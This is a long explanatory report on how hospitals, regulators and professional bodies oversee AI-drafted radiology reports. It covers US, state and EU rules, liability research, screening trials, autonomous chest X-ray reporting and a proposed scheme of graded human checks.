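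*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, the company's announcement, includes some early results. In a pilot study, radiologists completed reports 49% faster with a draft than without one. In the company's own tests on 14 important findings, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. This suggests that drafts could catch many human errors, but the announcement doesn't give the number of false findings in the drafts or show that radiologists would have kept the true ones.

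Palmer reports that radiology practices were already using AI drafting tools on patients' scans in studies approved by institutional review boards, the committees that protect people who take part in research. In June 2026, Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut was planning to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units within a month, so the first patients helped or harmed by these drafts may be critically ill.

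A review board can require changes to a study before approving it, so it could insist on an independent read for X-rays from intensive care. This lets a hospital set stricter checks for some decisions before any national rule does, but only for as long as the study runs.

The FDA also has to decide how to test a product that can mention thousands of findings. Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, told Palmer that testing every one would be infeasible. Each finding also comes with a location, a severity and often a comparison with an earlier scan. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, finds them generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. Those details decide a T category or the side of an operation, so a future clearance based mainly on whether drafts name the right findings wouldn't show whether the drafts are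 safe for staging or surgery.

### State laws on clinicians' review

State law can go further than the FDA because states regulate medical practice. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review all the records it creates in line with the state medical board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI. Reviewing an AI draft is therefore a legal duty for radiologists in Texas. But the duty is the same for every record, and the law doesn't require an independent read or a second reader for any diagnosis.

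California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages that healthcare providers write with generative AI to tell patients about their clinical information. Each message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The law therefore encourages review without requiring it, and a quick read seems to be enough to qualify for the exemption.

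Another California law, Senate Bill 1120, requires health insurers to have a licensed professional make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. It shows that a legislature can require a human check on a particular decision, but it covers refusals to pay for care, not diagnoses. The American College of Radiology notes that some states may also require radiologists to report the AI's output, so a hospital needs legal advice for each state in which it reads scans.

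### Europe's rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act addresses human oversight more directly than US device law does. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by an outside body before it can be sold. Software that drafts reports from images will usually meet both conditions.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

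- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system or stop it

Article 26 covers deployers, which would include hospitals. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. A hospital that gave a radiologist 200 drafts to sign in a shift would struggle to argue it had provided the necessary support, although no court has yet decided how much time is enough.

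Article 14 requires oversight to be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. This allows stricter checks on a staging scan than on a routine follow-up, but doesn't require them. A radiologist who can override a draft also hasn't necessarily checked it. A hospital could give its radiologists an "edit" button and training on automation bias, and still not know whether any of them checked the adrenal glands.

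The Act is stricter about AI systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. EU lawmakers did not require a similar two-person check for cancer staging or surgery.

EU device law classifies diagnostic and treatment software by the harm a wrong clinical decision could cause. Software that informs a diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could lead to an operation or a serious decline in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An international risk grid for medical software takes a similar approach. A higher class means a stricter assessment of the manufacturer, but the radiologist may use a class III product in the same way as a class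 IIa one.

The AI Act's requirements for medical devices were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that EU negotiators agreed on in 2026, moves that date to 2 August 2028. The change becomes law only after the European Parliament and the Council formally adopt it and the EU publishes it, so hospitals should confirm that both steps are complete before planning around the later date. On either timetable, Articles 14 and 26 don't yet apply to a radiology department's drafting software.

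Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements may never apply directly to AI in medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for these products. The requirements would no longer apply automatically, but the Commission could add similar ones through device law. Parliament and the Council must still approve the proposal. It would spare manufacturers from following two overlapping sets of rules, which is a reasonable aim. But device law mostly regulates manufacturers, so the hospital's duty to provide trained overseers with enough authority and support could disappear unless lawmakers restored it.

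### Standards from the profession

Professional bodies already set different rules for different decisions, and they could do so for checking AI-drafted reports. The American College of Radiology asks for urgent communication of critical findings, and breast screening programmes have long used two readers. But the professional bodies' documents on AI don't vary the rules for checking drafts according to the decision involved.

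The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written by the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, dates from May 2026. Such documents take effect on 1 October of the year they are approved. Its central idea is the "qualified end-user", a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images independently without the AI. They must also be trained in the particular tool and able to judge whether its output is valid.

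Under this definition, an emergency doctor who can't read a chest CT without help shouldn't be the only person checking an AI draft of one. The College also advises against communicating or permanently storing AI output until a qualified user has incorporated it into the normal report. A hospital that let clinicians see drafts before sign-off would be going against that advice.

For AI outside FDA regulation, including generative AI, the College recommends additional oversight, which may mean review by the institutional review board, more resources for monitoring, or a check by the hospital's lawyers. This recommendation depends on the tool's regulatory status rather than the consequences for the patient. A generative tool that drafts impressions would get the extra oversight even for reports on normal ankles, while an FDA-cleared program that measures tumours for staging would not.

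The College's document is also confusing about systems that draft whole reports. It describes foundation models that produce a complete interpretation as "not currently regulated by the FDA for use in patient care", and adds that nobody markets them for this use in the United States. It is safer to read the quoted words as meaning that the FDA hasn't authorised any such model, because the FDA's guidance is clear that software for analysing medical images is a device. But a hospital could take them to mean that it may use one as long as its own committee agrees.

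In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists states in a consultation draft that reports written by large language models need a radiologist's verification "for accuracy and context". Radiologists keep medicolegal responsibility for interpreting the images whether or not they used AI. In the draft, the College doesn't describe what verification involves or ask for more of it before cancer treatment or surgery.

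The draft protects independent reads mainly for trainees. It recommends that the software let them interpret the images before they see the AI's output, ideally with marks they can switch on and off. Some systems save the marks as part of a new image, where they can't be switched off. Under the draft, other radiologists would start with the AI's analysis already available. This is convenient, but the experiments on automation bias give no reason to think that only trainees need the protection.

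This guidance is still a draft. The Royal College of Radiologists' earlier edition, *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* (2021), was due for review in 2025 and was still the listed version in late August 2026. British departments can use the draft as a sign of where the profession is heading, but they shouldn't cite it as a settled standard.

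### Who is liable for a signed draft that was wrong?

In a US malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. The standard is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty would have done. Suppose a radiologist signs an AI draft that omits an adrenal metastasis, and a surgeon then removes part of the patient's lung. The AI's error is not in itself a defence. The court would ask whether a careful radiologist would have seen the metastasis, and whether the patient would then have avoided the operation.

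Others besides the radiologist may be liable. Employers are often liable for their employees' negligence, and a hospital can itself be negligent if it installs unsuitable software or doesn't train people to use it. The American College of Radiology's AI document states that practices and their qualified users both bear responsibility and liability for the care.

A patient could also sue the software company. In the United States, the company may argue that it gave the doctor proper warnings and that the doctor made the decision. Regulations that leave every diagnostic decision to "the clinical user" could support that argument. EU countries must apply a new product liability directive to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive explicitly covers software, and a patient who proves that a defective product caused the injury doesn't have to prove negligence.

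Professional guidance can influence a case without deciding it. The American College of Radiology says its AI document is educational and shouldn't establish a legal standard of care. In 2013, the Iowa Supreme Court refused to treat another of the College's standards as a national rule on who could perform a procedure. But the College also cites an opinion from a 2003 Arizona case in which a judge considered such standards useful for determining what a doctor owed the patient. A hospital that ignored the College's advice would be unwise to rely on the disclaimer. The College suggests that practitioners who depart substantially from its guidance document their reasons in the patient's record.

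### What mock jurors think of disagreeing with AI

Few legal cases have involved AI in radiology, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,334 US adults a description of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Within each scenario, the radiologist's mistake was always the same, but the descriptions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. The table gives the approximate share of participants who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

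| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| Found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly for overruling a correct AI, but were not clearly more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake. Using AI therefore exposed the radiologist to more blame without offering much protection. Telling participants how often the software raised false alarms made them more forgiving of a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

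These results suggest that liability could encourage radiologists to agree with the AI, at least when it reports a finding. A radiologist who deletes a true finding from a draft leaves a record of having ignored a warning, while keeping a false one may only lead to another scan and is less likely to bring a lawsuit. Nearly half of the aneurysms that only the AI reported at Northwell were false alarms. A radiologist who feared a lawsuit might report them all, and patients would undergo extra tests and perhaps unnecessary treatment. Bernstein and colleagues tested only missed diagnoses, so their study can't show how jurors would judge a radiologist who accepted a false finding that led to an operation.

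Older research also found a limited advantage in agreeing with AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who received AI advice on a drug dose. If the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. If the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice didn't protect the doctor in the same way.

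In a later experiment by Bernstein's group, participants again read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. About three-quarters blamed the radiologist for failing in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result already available. Only about half did so when the radiologist had first read the scan alone and then looked again with the AI. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the participants were giving credit for the way the radiologist had worked.

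The percentages in these studies are a poor guide to how often a radiologist would lose. The mock jurors read a short description alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together, and many claims settle before trial. The difference between the two ways of reading is more useful, because it suggests that an independent read could protect the radiologist as well as the patient. But an independent read would help in court only if the hospital could show that the radiologist had read the scan before opening the draft. A log of when the radiologist opened the images and the draft could be evidence of that, but it could also be evidence that they had barely looked at the scan.

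## How could decisions be sorted into tiers of oversight?

Current rules don't require hospitals to check an AI draft more carefully when more depends on it, so a hospital that wants graded checks has to design its own oversight tiers. An oversight tier is a group of decisions that require the same kind and amount of human checking. Regulators and researchers have published several ways to grade medical software, and a large trial in Swedish breast screening tested one way of grading human checks.

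### The regulators' risk grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, sorts software into categories in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's information carries in the decision. Information used to treat or diagnose carries the most weight, because someone will act on it at once or soon. Software that "drives" care guides the next test or treatment, and software that "informs" care doesn't trigger action in the near term. The highest category, IV, is for software with the greatest potential impact on patients.

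| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death or long-term disability. It is serious if accuracy matters mainly to avoid unnecessary procedures, such as a biopsy, or if timely treatment can prevent lasting harm but isn't needed within minutes.

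The grid doesn't mention draft reports, but its definitions suggest that a draft that a radiologist checks drives care, because it aids diagnosis, while one that a clinician acts on before sign-off is closer to a diagnosis.

| Decision | Condition | Radiologist checks the draft first | Clinician acts on the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer staging | Critical | III | IV |
| Emergency surgery for a perforated bowel | Critical | III | IV |
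| Planned surgery for a slipped disc | Serious | II | III |
| Escalation to critical care | Critical | III | IV |

A hospital that lets clinicians see drafts before sign-off therefore moves every decision up a category without changing the software.

The grid is less useful for deciding how to check a particular report. It grades products, and a product for several conditions goes into the highest category that applies. A system that drafts all kinds of reports would be in category III or IV even when it drafted a report on a sprained ankle. Applying the grid to single decisions helps, but three of the four rows above still fall in the same category, even though a staging scan can wait until tomorrow and a tension pneumothorax needs immediate treatment.

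The grid also treats errors as easier to detect when the condition isn't urgent. Extra time does help a surgeon catch a measurement that looks wrong, but it doesn't help them notice a finding that the draft left out. A later supplement, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), counts absent as well as incorrect information as a possible source of harm. It also calls for manufacturers to describe how independently the software acts, but it doesn't add these factors to the grid.

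### Levels of autonomy

Several authors have borrowed the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), some of whom work for the imaging AI company DeepTek, applied them to radiology as a whole in *Levels of Autonomous Radiology*. Bergui and Stecco (2026) applied them to reports in *Standardizing disclosure of artificial intelligence in radiology reports*. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* has a third scale that stops at level 4.

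| Level | Ghuwalewala and colleagues | Bergui and Stecco | *Controversies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI assists, and a radiologist approves every decision | AI turns a radiologist's notes into a report | AI separates normal from abnormal scans |
| 3 | AI decides alone under set conditions | AI drafts the report from the images, and a radiologist validates it | AI acts alone, and a radiologist approves complex cases |
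| 4 | AI decides alone and asks for help with complex cases | AI finalises routine reports, and radiologists audit some of them | No radiologist validates the result |

If a hospital board approves "level 3" AI, that could mean either that a radiologist checks the drafts or that no radiologist sees the reports. Any policy should therefore describe the oversight arrangement in words.

Even a clear scale measures how much of the work the software does, not how much harm a mistake would cause. Bergui and Stecco's level 3, for example, covers both a draft that reports a healthy chest and one that sends someone for lung surgery. Their main proposal, a line at the foot of each report stating how much AI contributed, is more useful because it would let the clinician tell a dictated report from an AI draft.

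*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) suggests dividing a reporting system by function. Transcribing speech, importing measurements, drafting impressions and triaging urgent cases carry different risks, so each should have its own testing and rules. This would stop a vendor from using good results on transcription to support a tool that drafts impressions. But whether a function is harmless or dangerous can also depend on the patient.

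### Who oversees the overseer?

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a broader framework for human oversight in any field, with AI-supported reading of head CT scans as one of their examples. They divide oversight into three layers:

- In real time, the radiologist compares the AI's output with the images and corrects it before it can harm the patient.
- Over weeks or months, senior radiologists and safety staff look for patterns, such as a rise in missed bleeds after a software update, and can restrict or suspend the AI.
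- Compliance officers and regulators check that the hospital and the vendor meet their legal duties.

The second layer matters for tiers because nobody can tell from one report whether its tier was too low. Someone has to review many reports and have the authority to move a whole class of decisions to a higher tier.

In the head CT example, a scan gets closer scrutiny when the radiologist and the AI disagree. This is sensible, but it works only if the radiologist has formed their own opinion, and a radiologist who starts from a finished draft may never disagree with it. Gaube and colleagues warn that an AI's missed findings can create "unwarranted reassurance". In their example, the radiologist also decides whether to accept an output, so it doesn't establish which decisions need an independent read.

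### The tested precedent: breast screening

MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, tested whether software can safely decide which mammograms need the usual two radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.

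| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | None |
| 8–9 | One | Shown after a first look without them |
| 10 | Two | Shown after a first look without them |

The software also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false.

The trial had several safeguards that a hospital could copy. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone. If the software failed to process an examination, two radiologists read it as usual, so a technical fault led to more checking. Difficult cases could go to a meeting of two radiologists. But the reads weren't fully independent, because radiologists saw the risk score from the start and the second reader could see the first reader's assessment.

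Single reading for most women explains the 44% fall in workload, but it could also have missed cancers that then appeared between screening rounds, known as interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report the final results:

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
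|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI. The results are compatible with between 35% fewer and 18% more, so the AI group stayed within that limit, though not by much.

The trial is strong evidence that a hospital can reduce human checking for some patients without making screening worse. But it isn't evidence that one radiologist is as good as two, because the AI both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, and the trial can't separate the two effects. The marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers than a second reader would have.

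It's also unclear whether all the extra detections helped. In the interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, which covered about 80,000 women, screening found 41 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, but 22 of them were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never have threatened the woman's life. As Sánchez points out, the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis. It also covered only one country and one screening round, and results could differ with less experienced radiologists, according to AJMC (2026).

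Other screening studies also had encouraging results. When Denmark's programme added AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist with AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. But *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, advises against combining such trials' results into one figure because the trials addressed different questions.

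A Norwegian proposal would go further and send only high-risk scans to a radiologist. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that, in a retrospective study of 30,724 examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In MASAI, one radiologist still read the scans with the lowest scores. That reader may be important. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10, so most would have been in the single-reader group.

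None of these studies tested AI drafts. Screening software produces a number for one question, which researchers can compare with cancer registries a few years later. A draft of an abdominal CT report covers dozens of questions, often without a number for any of them, and no registry records a missed abscess. A hospital that copies MASAI's design therefore can't assume it will get the same results.

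### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

The lowest tier already in use involves less oversight than ordinary sign-off. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it can classify them as normal with high confidence. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* reports that ChestLink received the CE mark, which allows its sale in Europe, in March 2022. Sectra, a Swedish imaging company that has since bought Oxipit, recommends the product in *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* for departments that already run a semi-autonomous version and are ready to take normal X-rays off the worklist. In June 2025, Oxipit (2025) announced Norway's first pilot of ChestLink, at Vestre Viken Health Trust.

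IMDRF calls this arrangement "conditionally autonomous", because the software acts alone on normal results and leaves abnormal ones to a clinician.

The case for autonomous reporting is strongest where patients wait a long time for a report. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026). The paper proposes letting clinicians ask for a radiologist's review of any X-ray that the AI has reported.

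The software also seems to miss few abnormalities. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) pooled the published studies and found an average sensitivity of 97.8%, with a plausible range of 94.8% to 99.1%. On average, the software could report 42.3% of X-rays by itself. The paper reports that radiologists' sensitivity ranges from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease.

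Suppose half of 1,000 chest X-rays are abnormal. At the average rates, the software would report 423 as normal and be wrong about 11 of them, or one in 38. If its true sensitivity were 94.8%, it would be wrong about 26. A radiologist at the top of the published range would miss 22 or 23 of the 500 abnormal X-rays.

The main objection to counting misses is that it leaves out how serious they are, so a hospital could have fewer misses but more harm. In a 2024 study, AI was accurate at excluding disease, but its mistakes were potentially more serious than radiologists', according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input*.

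These misses are also hard to correct, because a clinician will request a review only if something about the patient doesn't fit the report, and early lung cancer often causes no symptoms.

Some of the evidence is also limited because it treats the original reports as correct. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a UK evaluation that compared ChestLink with 82,761 existing reports, which another program had sorted into normal and abnormal. This comparison can't detect an abnormality that both the first reader and ChestLink missed.

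Removing 42% of the X-rays from radiologists' workload would save less than 42% of their reading time, because normal X-rays are usually the quickest to read. One Danish study estimated that AI could report more than 20% of all chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice, but its lead author wanted a prospective test before widespread use, according to RSNA News' *Using AI to Exclude Pathology on X-rays*. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has asked its members to supervise autonomous AI closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*.

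None of this justifies skipping the check on a normal report from an ordinary drafting system. ChestLink works without a radiologist only when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal. An ordinary drafting system has to write a report for every scan, and some tend to report normal findings whatever the scan shows.

### Choosing a tier

The published schemes and the evidence on staging, surgery and critical care suggest six criteria:

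| Criterion | Points to a higher tier | Points to a lower tier |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | An error could kill or disable the patient | An error would cause brief discomfort |
| Reversibility | The next step is an operation | The next step is another scan |
| Time available | There is time for a second opinion | The patient needs treatment now |
| Later checks | Nobody will look at the images again | A surgeon will measure again before operating |
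| AI's error rate on this task | High or unknown | Low in tests on the hospital's own scans |
| Visibility of an error | The draft would leave something out | The draft would contradict itself |

Urgent cases are harder to sort, because a patient who may need a chest drain could be seriously harmed by an error but can't wait for a second reader. The hospital should still check the AI's draft in these cases, but change the kind of check and its order. The radiologist first verifies the one finding that treatment depends on, then phones the team and reads the rest of the scan while treatment begins.

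A hospital should count a later check, such as a tumour board or a surgeon's review, as a safeguard only if someone there searches the images, and only against the errors they could find.

The criteria can be combined into a rough estimate of how much good an extra minute of checking does. Let e be the share of drafts with a particular error, g the extra share of those errors that a longer check would catch, and b the share that someone else would catch in time anyway. Let H be the harm from one uncaught error and t the length of the extra check in minutes. The harm prevented per minute is:

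e × g × (1 − b) × H / t

The next table compares two checks, using invented values:

| | Metastases before lung surgery | Fracture in a sprained ankle |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with the error (e) | 4% | 4% |
| Extra errors caught (g) | 50% | 50% |
| Caught later anyway (b) | 20% | 50% |
| Harm per error (H) | 100 | 2 |
| Extra minutes (t) | 4 | 2 |
| Harm prevented per minute | 0.40 | 0.01 |

A minute spent on the lung patient prevents 40 times as much harm, although the AI is equally unreliable in both cases. Nobody can measure H precisely, but the gap is so wide that even large errors in H wouldn't change the ranking. Two decisions that score about the same probably belong in the same tier.

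### An illustrative set of tiers

The four tiers below are an untested illustration, and a hospital would have to set the boundaries and times from its own data. A radiologist looks at the images in every tier.

| Tier | What happens | Possible examples | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary sign-off | One radiologist reviews the images and the draft, then edits and signs | Sprained ankle, routine check of a healing fracture | None |
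| 2. Targeted verification | The radiologist also checks the statements that decide the next step, such as a size, side or comparison | Aneurysm near the repair threshold, position of a breathing tube | 1 minute |
| 3. Independent read | The radiologist reads the scan and records a conclusion before opening the draft | First cancer staging scan, suspected appendicitis | 4 minutes |
| 4. Independent second reader | A second radiologist reads the scan without seeing the draft or the first conclusion | Scan that alone rules out spread before major cancer surgery | 15 minutes |

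Tier 3 differs from tier 2 in both the amount and the order of work. In tier 3, the radiologist searches the images first, then uses the draft to check their own findings.

In tier 4, one of the two radiologists should be responsible for the final report, and a third should decide if they can't agree. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that responsibility could become unclear between two people who were both officially overseeing the AI. Two radiologists could likewise each sign less carefully because the other is also checking.

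Some cases should move to a higher tier of oversight regardless of where they start. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* recommends sending all borderline or ambiguous scans to expert radiologists. Cases read by a trainee working alone at night should also move up, because inexperienced readers were the most easily misled in the experiments on automation bias.

### When a missed finding lowers the tier

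Having software scan the draft for words such as "metastasis", "perforation" or "haemorrhage" would be the easiest way to assign tiers, but it can give a low tier to the patients who most need an independent read. If the draft misses a metastasis, it reads as reassuring, so the software gives it a low tier and the patient gets only an ordinary sign-off.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients having staging scans have a metastasis. The drafts report it in 80 of them, omit it in 20, and also report a metastasis in 50 patients who don't have one. Assume that radiologists catch 40% of the omissions at ordinary sign-off and 70% with an independent read. The hospital could choose scans for an independent read in two ways:

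| Rule | Independent reads | Extra time | Omissions caught | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft mentions a metastasis | 130 | 520 minutes | 8 | 12 |
| The doctor requested the scan for staging | 1,000 | 4,000 minutes | 14 | 6 |

Under the first rule, the extra reads can remove false metastases but don't catch any more omissions. The second rule catches six more omissions, each requiring nearly ten hours of radiologists' time. That is a lot of time, though it may be small compared with the harm of removing part of a patient's lung for no benefit. The hospital could reduce the time needed by limiting independent reads to patients who might have surgery.

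The draft's text can still be useful for moving a scan to a higher tier. If the draft mentions free air in the abdomen, the scan should move up even if the doctor requested it for kidney stones. But a reassuring draft should never move a scan to a lower tier.

The starting tier therefore has to come from information that doesn't depend on the draft. The reason for the scan is the obvious choice, because the request exists before the AI processes an image. Requests are often vague, however, so when one doesn't state a reason, someone should ask for it or the case should start one tier higher.

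The patient's history can show that a case needs closer oversight than the request alone suggests. For example, a request about suspected kidney stones suggests tier 1 or 2, but if the patient had lung cancer two years ago, that is a good reason to search his adrenal glands and liver before opening the draft. Recent surgery and anticoagulant treatment also make an overlooked finding more dangerous.

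Alerts from a second program that examines the images could also move a scan to a higher tier of oversight. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes software that compares the radiologist's report with findings detected on the scan and raises an alert only when they differ. The drafting program and the second program may still miss the same tumour, especially if their developers trained them on similar data, so the absence of an alert is only weak evidence that the report is correct.

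That leaves patients whose request, history and draft all look harmless. To find out how often the AI misses something in this group, the hospital has to give a random sample of their scans a full independent read. The sampling is meant to test the tier, and it won't protect most of the patients, because a 5% sample finds at most 5% of the errors. If 300 randomly chosen tier 1 scans contain no serious omission, the true rate is probably below 1%, but six would mean the hospital has put the wrong scans in tier 1. The second readers should not see the draft, or the sample will understate the errors.

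### What graded checks cost

Suppose a department has 100 studies to report and sorts them into the four illustrative tiers:

| Tier | Studies | Extra minutes each | Total extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 | 45 |
| All | 100 | – | 118 |

Spending 2 extra minutes on every study would take 200 minutes. The graded checks take 41% less time, yet the 15 studies in the top two tiers get much more attention. If a second radiologist also reads a random three of the 60 tier 1 studies, at 5 minutes each, the total rises to 133 minutes.

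Whether a department has time for these checks depends on how much time the drafts save. In the small chest CT pilot by Acosta and colleagues, drafts cut the median reporting time by 138 seconds, or roughly 230 minutes per 100 scans. Graded checks would use about half of that saving, and uniform checks nearly all of it. For X-rays at Northwestern, drafts saved about 29 seconds each, or 49 minutes per 100. With the mix of tiers in the table, the checks would take more than twice as long as the drafts saved. An X-ray list would normally have far fewer studies in the top tiers, but if a department puts many X-rays there, the drafts may not save any time.

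The total time also depends heavily on the number of second reads. If cautious staff move five studies from tier 1 to tier 4, the total rises from 118 minutes to 193, almost as much as the uniform check takes. A cancer centre could easily exceed that with a sensible policy, because so many of its scans are used to decide on major treatment. Even if the total is low, a second reader may be hard to find, because a small hospital may have only one radiologist who can read a liver MRI.

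### Should every draft get the same check?

There is a good case for uniform checking, because it is simple to teach and audit, and nobody can put a scan in the wrong tier. Dangerous findings also turn up on scans that doctors ordered for something minor, as the incidental brain aneurysms did. Radiologists might take a low tier as a sign that the scan is probably normal and look less carefully. A patient harmed by an error in tier 1 could reasonably ask why the hospital had decided to check less.

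A uniform check has to be short enough to apply to every study. Two minutes is more than most ankle studies need, but too little to search the lungs, liver, adrenal glands and bones. An independent read of every CT scan would probably be safer than any system of tiers, but few departments have enough radiologists. For the rest, the best compromise seems to be for a radiologist to look at the images of every study and to add graded checks, with the extra time going where it prevents the most harm. This keeps the main advantage of uniform checking, though nobody has tested the combination on AI drafts.

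Where radiologists are very scarce, even the uniform minimum may be too much. A patient who waits more than 30 days for an X-ray to be read gets no benefit from a radiologist's eventual careful reading. Many patients would be better off with an AI that misses 2% of abnormalities but reports the same day. Radiologists in Denmark and Kenya interviewed for *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* also saw a role for AI in filtering out normal X-rays and clearing backlogs.

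But hospitals with few radiologists also have few people to notice when the AI goes wrong, and their patients and scanners may differ from those in the studies. Before allowing reports without a radiologist, such a hospital should test the software on its own scans and compare the results with the care its patients get now, including the delays. It should limit these reports to one type of scan and one question, as ChestLink does, and use the time saved to check staging scans, surgical referrals and emergencies properly.

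## How can a hospital make sure the required checks happen?

A hospital can require an independent read for every staging scan, but radiologists may still look at the AI draft first if it is already on the screen. The hospital therefore has to build the checks into PACS, the RIS and the reporting software, and then find out whether radiologists do them or click past them.

### What the radiologist sees first

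PACS can hide the AI's marks until the radiologist has recorded a conclusion, if the marks are in a separate layer. The reporting software has to hide the draft text until then too.

The Royal College of Radiologists' consultation draft recommends that the AI analysis be ready before anyone starts to read a scan, but also that trainees form their own view before seeing it, partly so that they learn to find abnormalities themselves. A department can do both by hiding the finished analysis until the trainee has formed a view. A hospital could also hide the AI's output from qualified radiologists on chosen scans.

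The evidence that reading the images before seeing the AI's output protects radiologists' judgement is fairly weak. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and in later sessions with AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. When radiologists saw a wrong grade before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it after an initial read, they changed their answer to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). With so few cases, the data are compatible with anything from a benefit of about 12 percentage points from reading first to a harm of about 8.

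Both rates fell to about 17% when heatmaps showed which areas had influenced the AI. However, the heatmap session came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Heatmaps also seem unlikely to help much with a tumour that the AI overlooked.

An independent read should help most in catching omissions, which this experiment didn't test. A radiologist who has already written "2 cm left adrenal nodule" will probably notice if the nodule is missing from the draft.

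Recording the first conclusion also lets the hospital see what the AI changed. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), readers entered a diagnosis and their confidence in it before seeing the AI result and again afterward, so the researchers could separate readers' own mistakes from those made after seeing the AI result.

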